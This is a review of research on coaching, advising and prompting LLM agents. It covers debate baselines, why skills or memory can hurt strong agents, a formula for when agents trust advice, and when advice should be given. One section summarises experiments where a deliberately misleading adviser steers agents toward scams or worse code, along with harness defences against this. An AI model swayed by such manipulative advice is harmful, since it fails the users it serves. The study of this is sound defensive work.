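If weak agents gain more from a second attempt than strong ones do, any system that gives agents another attempt will seem to lose value as they improve, even if its advice has no effect. The extra computation can therefore create a false capability threshold.

*PACE* reports an audit of nine studies of communicating agents. In 123 comparisons, a team beat a single answer from one model, but in 53 of these the advantage disappeared when the single model could answer several times and combine the results. Against baselines of this kind, or with matched budgets, the teams scored 4.2 points lower on average, and their average score was lower in eight of the nine studies.

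One of those studies covered 14 combinations of model and benchmark. A single answer was right 67.0% of the time, and a debate between five agents was right 71.5% of the time. But a vote over the five answers the agents had given before the debate was right 74.7% of the time, so the discussion itself lowered accuracy by about 3 points.

Even that vote is a lenient baseline, because it uses fewer tokens than the debate. If *K* agents debate for *T* rounds and read each other's latest answers, the debate costs as many tokens as this number of independent answers:

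*KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*

Here *r* is the answer's share of the combined tokens in one prompt and its answer. With five agents, two rounds and answers as long as the prompt, the total is 10 + 10 = 20 answers.

*PACE* classifies the budgets behind the 45% rule as only approximately matched, because Kim and colleagues equalised the maximum number of steps. *PACE* also includes diagnostics for its own capability threshold, but describes them as exploratory, so they can't confirm the 45% figure.

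Help may also lose value because the agent gets better at using computation alone. Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, use a model to compare one agent that thinks for longer with a team that adds members. In their model, while accuracy is still close to guessing, the team does better only if its performance grows faster with the budget than the single agent's. Shared mistakes and information lost between agents slow the team's improvement. By this reasoning, an agent that becomes better at long reasoning needs a team less, even if the team works as well as before.

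### When guidance gets in the way

Fixed instructions are a simpler test, because the help stays the same while the agent changes. Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, gave three OpenAI models school maths problems with no instructions, a request to think step by step, or strict rules to use only the numbers and relationships in the problem and no outside common sense. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

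| Model | Problems | No instructions | Step by step | Strict rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 100 | 86.0 | 91.0 | 93.0 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 88.0 | 93.0 | 97.0 |
| GPT-5 | 1,317 | 94.0 | 96.4 | 94.0 |

Khan calls this the "Prompting Inversion". In one problem, a host needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of those invited won't come. GPT-4o subtracted the absent guests twice when it reasoned step by step, and adding the rules prevented this error. But the rules caused GPT-5 to make mistakes. When asked for the price of a $40 shirt after a 25% discount and a further 10% off the sale price, GPT-5 with the rules stopped at $30 because the problem didn't state the second discount in dollars.

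The results show more clearly that the rules stopped helping than that they did harm. GPT-5 did as well with the rules as with no instructions, and worse only than with the simpler request. It made 79 errors with the rules and 48 with the simpler request, a gap that is hard to explain by chance. But with GPT-4o, the rules' advantage over that request came from only four problems. GPT-5 also had little room to improve, and Khan ran each test once.

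Chen and colleagues' study of memory for coding agents has stronger evidence of harm. They gave five agents the same document about past work. The three that fixed at most 31.3% of bugs without it gained between 1.0 and 4.1 percentage points. The two that fixed more than 47% lost between 2.0 and 9.1 points, depending on the version of the memory, and Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 47.5% to 39.4%. An ideal version of the document produced the same pattern, so poor retrieval wasn't the cause. Chen and colleagues think the document replaced reasoning that would have led the strong agents to the bug. Each agent had only one run in this comparison, and five agents are too few to locate the point between 31% and 47% where the document starts to hurt.

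A formula from *BaRe-Mem* (2026) shows why the same adviser can become a bad bet. Let κ be the agent's chance of being right alone, ρ its chance with reliable advice, and δ the amount by which unreliable advice lowers its chance. Consulting the adviser pays only if the probability that the advice is reliable exceeds:

δ / (ρ + δ − κ)

Suppose ρ is 0.9 and δ is 0.1. An agent that is right 50% of the time should ask for advice when that advice is reliable more than 20% of the time. An agent that is right 80% of the time needs advice that is reliable more than 50% of the time, and one that is right 88% of the time needs more than 83%. Advice that is reliable 60% of the time is therefore useful to the first two agents but not the third. If better advice also raised ρ for the stronger agent, the required reliability would rise more slowly.

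Training can also build in what outside help used to supply. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) reports that, among agents that build machine-learning systems, a stronger model in a basic harness tends to catch up with a weaker model in a specialised one. The suggested reason is that newer models have had more training as coding agents, but this is only a hypothesis. Much smaller models still depend heavily on their harness. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) compared five harnesses on models with 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters and found that the choice of harness still mattered at the largest size.

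### When stronger agents gain more

Agents can't supply knowledge they have never had. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested skills written by people with expertise in the task. These gave general methods and never the answer. Across 87 tasks and 18 combinations of model and harness, the skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%.

Fifteen of the models ran in the same harness, which makes them easier to compare. The next table groups them by baseline, and its last column partly corrects for the ceiling.

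| Success rate alone | Models | Average gain (points) | Gain as share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | 3 | 13.2 | 17% |
| 25–35% | 8 | 19.3 | 28% |
| Above 40% | 4 | 10.6 | 20% |

The gains peak in the middle, as the edge-of-competence hypothesis predicts, and this is better evidence than WebCoach's three agents could provide. But the pattern is less clear at both ends. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which gained only 4.1 points, pulls down the weak models' average; the other two gained 16.8 and 18.8. GPT-5.5 had the highest baseline, 51.5%, and still gained 15.8 points, equal to 33% of its failures. That is a larger share than for most of the models with lower baselines.

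How much an agent gains from help depends almost as much on the harness as on the agent's baseline. Claude Opus 4.7 gained 11.1 points in the shared harness and 18.2 in Anthropic's own, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 19.0 in the shared harness and 24.8 in Google's. A strong agent may therefore seem to have outgrown help when it can't use the help well in that harness.

The source of the skills made a larger difference. Three strong agents that wrote their own skills before starting scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than they did with no skills, while human-written skills raised their scores by 18.2 to 24.8 points. Some of the agents' own skills contained mistakes stated confidently, and writing them took effort away from the task. A coach that knows no more than the agent may do similar harm. The human-written skills helped most in natural science, with a gain of 28.8 points, and least in mathematics,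 with a gain of 9.7. Li and colleagues suggest that models already know more of the relevant methods in fields like mathematics.

Stronger agents may also use more help at once. In *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026), a strong model's score rose from 64.3% to 80.4% as the number of guidelines in its prompt grew from none to 191. A weaker model did best with about 29 guidelines, and it did no better with all 199 than with a core set of 24. Gemma-4-31B, which the paper describes as too weak to apply the guidelines, gained nothing overall. The researchers had expected the largest gains where there was the most room to improve, but the guidelines mostly turned near-misses into successes.

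A weak agent may fail to benefit from advice because of how the advice is written. In *Skill Transfer* (2026), weaker agents did worse with skills written for a strong agent than with no skill in six of eight tests. GPT-5.4 mini's score on spreadsheet tasks, for example, fell from 48.0% to 39.5%. The skills left out steps that the strong agent took without being told. Versions adapted to the weaker agents beat the originals in all eight tests, by 4.7 to 23.0 points. Koyluoglu similarly found that small agents did best with exact instructions, while a stronger one could use general directions.

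Other comparisons show no clear pattern. *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026) found no reliable benefit from skills for small, large or reasoning models, though it tested older models and skills written by a language model. A survey, *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), lists several studies in which weaker agents gained more in relative terms. A low starting score makes the same improvement larger in relative terms, and the survey warns that the studies' harnesses and measures differ too much for direct comparison.

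### A better experiment

A better experiment would vary the agent, the tasks and the help separately. One coach would advise several sizes and generations of the same model family in the same harness. Researchers would first run each agent several times on a large pool of tasks, then use the results to choose easy, medium and hard sets for that agent. If a small and a large agent each solved 40% of their own medium set but one gained more from the coach, the baseline couldn't explain the difference. Agent size couldn't explain a difference in gains between the same agent's medium and hard sets. Reusing the sorting runs to measure the gains would again let luck distort the results, so the researchers would need fresh runs.

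Every agent would work under several conditions:

- alone, with its normal budget
- alone, with as many tokens as the agent and coach use together
- with irrelevant advice of the same length
- with advice from a coach that sees only what the agent sees
- with advice from a coach that also has information the agent lacks

The second condition measures the value of extra computation, and the third measures the effect of interruption. The difference between the last two conditions shows how much of the benefit comes from information. Results should include both partial-credit and all-or-nothing scores, and count rescued and ruined runs separately.

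*SkillBuffBench* (2026) describes a similar design for skills. Every model runs in each of four harnesses, with and without memory. It is given no skill, a hand-picked skill or a library of skills to choose from. Testing several models is essential because the same skill can affect them differently. In *Evaluating Frontier-Model Agent Skills with Open-Weight Models in a Science Gateway* (2026), one change to a skill helped one model substantially, a second partly and a third not at all.

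The experiment would also need many kinds of task. Before they began, Yang and Shi calculated that 18 combinations of model and company, with 50 tasks each and three runs per task, would detect a slope of −0.30 about 94% of the time. That calculation allowed for variation between tasks but didn't allow for some models suiting one company better than another. The combinations in their main analysis varied 18.6 times as much as the sampling of tasks could explain. More runs of the same tasks wouldn't fix this, so an experiment looking for a threshold should add more kinds of task instead.

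## Can an agent tell good advice from bad, and who should decide when it is given?

A coach can be wrong quite often and still be useful, provided the agent follows its good advice more readily than its bad advice. An agent that follows all the advice takes on the coach's errors, while one that ignores it gains nothing from having a coach. Small coaches make many mistakes. After Gandhi and colleagues trained one to imitate Claude Opus 4.6, a language model graded a sample of the coach's critiques. It rated 18% as recommending the wrong next steps and another 53% as pointing in the right direction but too vague.

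### How much should an agent trust its coach?

Suppose an agent succeeds on 70% of tasks alone, and its coach gives good advice on 60%. To keep things simple, following good advice always leads to success, following bad advice always leads to failure, and the coach's mistakes are unrelated to the agent's. When the agent ignores the coach, it does as well as it would have alone.

| Chance of following good advice | Chance of following bad advice | Success rate |
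|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 70% |
| 100% | 100% | 60% |
| 50% | 50% | 65% |
| 90% | 30% | 78% |
| 100% | 0% | 88% |

Let *s* be the agent's success rate alone, *q* the share of advice that is good, *g* the chance that the agent follows good advice and *b* the chance that it follows bad advice. The recovery rate is then *q*·*g* and the disruption rate is (1 − *q*)·*b*, so the earlier formula becomes:

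change in success rate = *q*·*g*·(1 − *s*) − (1 − *q*)·*b*·*s*

If the agent can't tell good advice from bad, *g* equals *b* and the change is *g*·(*q* − *s*), so advice helps only if the coach is right more often than the agent. A coach that is right less often can help only if the agent can tell its good advice from its bad, and the agent has to get better at this as its own success rate rises. With this coach, an agent that succeeds 70% of the time has to be at least 1.6 times as likely to follow good advice as bad, and one that succeeds 90% of the time has to be at least six times as likely. If the coach and agent tend to fail on the same tasks, both the gains and the losses shrink, because good advice comes mostly on tasks the agent would have completed without it, and bad advice mostly on tasks it would have failed anyway.

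An ideal agent would weigh the coach's record against its own confidence. If it is 70% sure of one of two answers, and a coach that is right 60% of the time picks the other, Bayes' rule lowers its confidence to 0.28/(0.28 + 0.18), or 61%, so it should keep its answer. Language models seem to overreact to this kind of disagreement. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports that opposing advice changed a model's confidence 2.58 times as much as it should have, while supporting advice changed it only about 1.1 times as much as it should have. If the first ratio applied here, the agent's confidence would fall to about 46%, and it would switch to the less reliable coach's answer.

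### Good and bad advisers

Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested how agents respond to advisers with good and bad intentions. The agents worked on three kinds of task: finding a safe download among real websites (4 tasks), choosing the best of four online listings while avoiding a scam (10 tasks), and choosing which of four code changes to accept (10 tasks). The agents ran on Grok 4.5, GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Opus 4.8. The adviser was always GPT-5, which had the best solution to every task and either recommended it or argued for a worse one.

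Working alone, the agents succeeded 71.2% of the time, and the six models' averages ranged from 67.2% to 74.4%. Good advice raised the overall average to 91.1%, and bad advice lowered it to 30.6%. The paper reports these changes as +19.9% and −40.6%, but those figures are percentage points, and the relative changes are +28% and −57%.

At these rates, advice would have to be good about two-thirds of the time for the agents to do better with it than without it. That figure doesn't apply directly to a weak coach. The coach's honest mistakes would probably be less persuasive than arguments designed to mislead, but its good advice would also be worse than GPT-5's, because the coach wouldn't know the answer.

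Better agents showed no sign of being more discerning. Across the 18 pairings of model and task type, success without advice did not reliably predict success under bad advice (correlation 0.28, p = 0.25). Gemini and DeepSeek had the two highest averages without advice, yet Gemini lost the least under bad advice, 27.8 points, and DeepSeek lost the most, 48.3. Claude Opus 4.8 lost only 10 points on code but 75 on web navigation, where each task counts for 25 points. The test has little power to settle the question, though, because the six models' averages without advice were within about 7 points of each other.

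The agents could often recognise bad advice when asked to. Robinson and colleagues had them rate each recommended action from −1 (completely against the goal) to 1 (ideal). Bad recommendations averaged −0.47 and good ones +0.54. Much of the problem was therefore that agents didn't use their own judgement before acting.

### Getting agents to use their judgement

Warning the agent that the advice may be manipulative raised its success rate from 31% to 49% when the advice was bad, but lowered it from 91% to 76% when the advice was good.

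Robinson and colleagues also built a harness that separates the judgement from the adviser's arguments. One query extracts the recommended action, a second rates it without seeing the advice, and a third chooses an action independently. The harness then updates λ, its trust in the adviser, and follows the advice if λ exceeds τ, an estimate of the agent's own ability. If λ starts at 0.5 and the action's rating is *v*, their formulas reduce to this for the first piece of advice:

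λ = 0.5 + 0.25 × *v* × |*v*|

After one piece of advice, λ must therefore be between 0.25 and 0.75. The shopping and code tasks involve only one decision, so setting τ to 0.2 makes the agent follow all advice and setting it to 0.8 makes it follow none. The table shows average success rates for these two tasks. Agents working alone averaged 67% on them.

| Treatment of advice | Bad advice (%) | Good advice (%) |
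|---|---|---|
| No harness | 31 | 95 |
| τ = 0.2 (follow everything) | 0 | 100 |
| τ = 0.5 (follow anything rated above zero) | 57 | 97 |
| τ = agent's own success rate | 65 | 78 |
| τ = 0.8 (follow nothing) | 67 | 69 |

Robinson and colleagues recommend setting τ to the agent's own success rate. For an agent that succeeds 70% of the time, this means following only advice rated above about 0.89, which is close to ignoring the coach. Across all three kinds of task, this setting led to scores of 67% with bad advice and 74% with good advice. Even a coach that knew the answers added less than 3 points to the unaided score.

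On shopping and code, τ = 0.5 looks like a better compromise. Advice would help on balance if it were good just over a quarter of the time, compared with more than half the time without the harness. But the same setting failed on web navigation, where agents with good advice succeeded only 33% of the time, compared with 79% alone. They rated almost every website as risky, including the right ones, so the harness rejected good recommendations. An agent can only discount advice sensibly if it can judge the options, and the best setting for one kind of task may work poorly for another.

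### A coach that can refuse an answer

A coach with the power to reject work can do harm even if the agent is free to ignore its hints. *Projecting the Emerging Mindset of SWE Agent* (Zhuo and Liu, 2026) tested such a coach with Ada, an agent that reads a code repository and explains an aspect of it, such as its architecture or how a feature works. After each step, a panel of judges assessed Ada's progress, and the coach used their reports to decide whether to let the run continue (pass), add guidance (hint), or send a conclusion back as premature (reject). Ada ran on GPT-4.1, while the judges and the coach ran on DeepSeek-V3.

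In 24 coached runs, Ada took 2.5 times as many steps as it did alone and opened 3.4 times as many files. The extra reading didn't improve its answers. Other language models scored how well the code Ada had seen supported each conclusion. These scores were mostly between 0.85 and 0.95 without coaching, and had a median of about 0.68 with it. Scores for the answers' relevance to the task also varied more with coaching, and more of them were very low.

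Coaching did not change how well Ada judged when to stop. The early part of each coached run looked much like an ordinary run, but later Ada repeatedly tried to finish and the coach would not let it. During this time, Ada spent less time reading code closely and more writing and resubmitting conclusions.

Bad guidance may not fully explain the lower scores. Long runs can exceed the model's context limit, and the software then drops older material, so Ada may have lost evidence it had already found. The study also used a single agent model and had no tests to show whether an answer was correct. Still, a coach that rejects an answer should at least identify the missing evidence, and the agent needs a way to finish if the coach is wrong.

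### Who notices the problem?

A coach that gives advice at fixed intervals looks at the run even if nobody has noticed that the agent is in trouble. Gandhi and colleagues' coaches and the bug-fixing version of Advisor Models work this way. But the advice may come too late, or when the agent is doing well.

A coach can instead step in when it predicts trouble, as WebCoach's does. This avoids needless interruptions only if the coach can recognise a failing run. *Opera* (Mei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) points out weaknesses in both scheduled and event-triggered reviews. An agent can repeat a failing command several times between scheduled reviews. Reviews triggered by visible events like errors miss silent failures, such as an agent confidently editing the wrong file.

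Their system, Opera, combines the two. A critic reviews the run at regular intervals and whenever the agent stalls, repeats itself, hits an error, reports that it has finished or submits its work. The critic can give no advice, and a separate check blocks advice that the evidence doesn't support. With GPT-5.6-Sol as the critic, Opera raised Qwen3.8-27B's success rate on DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks, from 32.4% to 41.3%. Two other critics on the same schedule raised it to 36.6% and 38.6%, so any advantage Opera has over them comes from the advice and the follow-up, not the timing.

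The agent can also decide when to ask, as in Polezhaev and colleagues' Caddie. This assumes that the agent can detect when it needs help. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) has the agent compare its estimated chance of succeeding alone with the value of handing over to a stronger model, and proves that the method depends on the accuracy of that estimate. For example, an agent that estimates its chance of success at 90% when it is actually 50% won't consult a coach that could raise it to 70%.

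Agents often fail to recognize when they need to ask for information. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) withheld information that agents needed and gave them a way to request it. Agents that passed 75–89% of the tests with complete information passed only 4–24% when they had to decide whether to ask. But after training, a 32-billion-parameter model asked more appropriately and completed more tasks, including in areas outside its training.

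### Timing rules compared

*Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct comparison of timing rules. The agent was Gemini 3 Flash and the adviser was the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro. Advice could arrive before a new instruction to the agent, when progress stalled, or just before the agent submitted its work. The agent could receive advice up to four times per task, except under the rule that used only the first opportunity. The table shows success rates in percent.

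| When the adviser steps in | Bug fixing | Terminal tasks | Phone-company service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 18.0 | 21.3 | 72.5 |
| First opportunity only | 24.0 | 24.0 | 70.0 |
| Every opportunity, up to four | 34.0 | 35.3 | 87.5 |
| Random opportunities | 28.0 | 30.7 | 85.8 |
| Start, end and stalls | 41.3 | 34.7 | 83.3 |
| When the agent system asks | 29.3 | 30.0 | 87.5 |
| Learned rule | 48.0 | 34.7 | 93.3 |

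The learned rule is a table of 24 situations, defined by how far the run has progressed, whether the latest output shows an error, and whether the adviser has already spoken. Training on practice runs determined in which situations a consultation was worthwhile. In bug fixing, the learned rule beat random timing by 20 points with almost the same number of consultations, about 2.8 per task against 2.5. It beat the simple rule of consulting at the start, at the end and when the agent stalls by only 6.7 points, which could be due to chance with 50 tasks run three times each. On terminal tasks, these two rules tied.

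The best moment for advice varied by task. In bug fixing, more than half of the learned rule's consultations came just before submission, while in customer service 82% came in the middle of the conversation. Timing matters less when more advice is available. With up to ten consultations instead of four, giving advice at every opportunity raised the success rate in bug fixing to about 55%, higher than with the learned rule.

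When the agent system's own coordinating model decided when to get advice, its main weakness was consulting too rarely. It did so only about once every two tasks, usually late in the run. But these consultations were valuable. In bug fixing, 0.41 consultations per task helped as much as 2.5 at random moments.

Requested advice may also be harder to ignore. In 58% of the bug-fixing runs that still failed under the learned rule, the main cause was that the agent ignored relevant advice. This was never the main cause when the system had asked for the advice itself, although it also received far less advice that way. Robinson and colleagues' agents had the opposite problem, but they were choosing from a few options and were given a persuasive argument for one of them. The bug-fixing agents often got advice when they were about to submit, so acting on it meant reopening the work.

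These results don't show how often an agent should consult a weak coach, because the adviser was stronger than the agent. They also don't cover a coach that steps in when it predicts failure. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026), which reported the earlier experiment with a small critic that raised alarms, compared such a coach with simple rules. On HotPotQA, where the critic had lowered the agent's score, blocking interruptions until after step 5 worked about as well as the critic's best setting, so predicting failure added little to a rule against interrupting early.

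Polezhaev and colleagues compared giving advice at a fixed step with giving it when the agent asks. They report four cases in which a fixed step did better, by 1.1 to 6.9 points, but they selected these cases to show that this can happen. Fixing the step is also risky. With one coach, Qwen3-4B succeeded 17.8% of the time with advice at step 3 and 30.9% with advice at step 4, compared with 21.6% with no coach. Step 4 was better than step 5 for a larger agent but worse for Qwen3-4B. In one airline task, advice at step 2 could stop the agent from pursuing the wrong database entry, but by step 3 the agent had already committed to it.

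Their agents asked for advice more readily than Sowietzki and colleagues' system did, perhaps because their prompts encouraged them to ask at least once. How often an agent asks therefore depends partly on its prompt and may not reflect how well it recognises difficulty.

### Does asking lead to success?

In all six of their comparisons on new kinds of task, Polezhaev and colleagues found that runs in which the agent asked for and received advice succeeded more often than uncoached runs on the same tasks. They note that this doesn't show that the advice caused the higher success rate, because the agent chose when to ask.

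For example, suppose an agent asks for advice only when it has found a likely answer and wants to check it. It finds one in half of its runs and succeeds in 70% of those, but in only 30% of the others, so its overall success rate is 50%. Even if the advice is useless, it will look helpful, because runs with advice will succeed 70% of the time and runs with no coach available 50%. An agent that asks only when it is stuck would make useful advice look harmful.

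A fair comparison includes every run in which the agent could have asked for advice, whether or not it did. Polezhaev and colleagues' main results include all of these runs, so the gains they report for Caddie aren't biased by counting only the runs in which the agent asked. To measure the value of the advice itself, researchers could choose at random, each time the agent asks, whether to deliver the coach's advice or let the agent continue without it.
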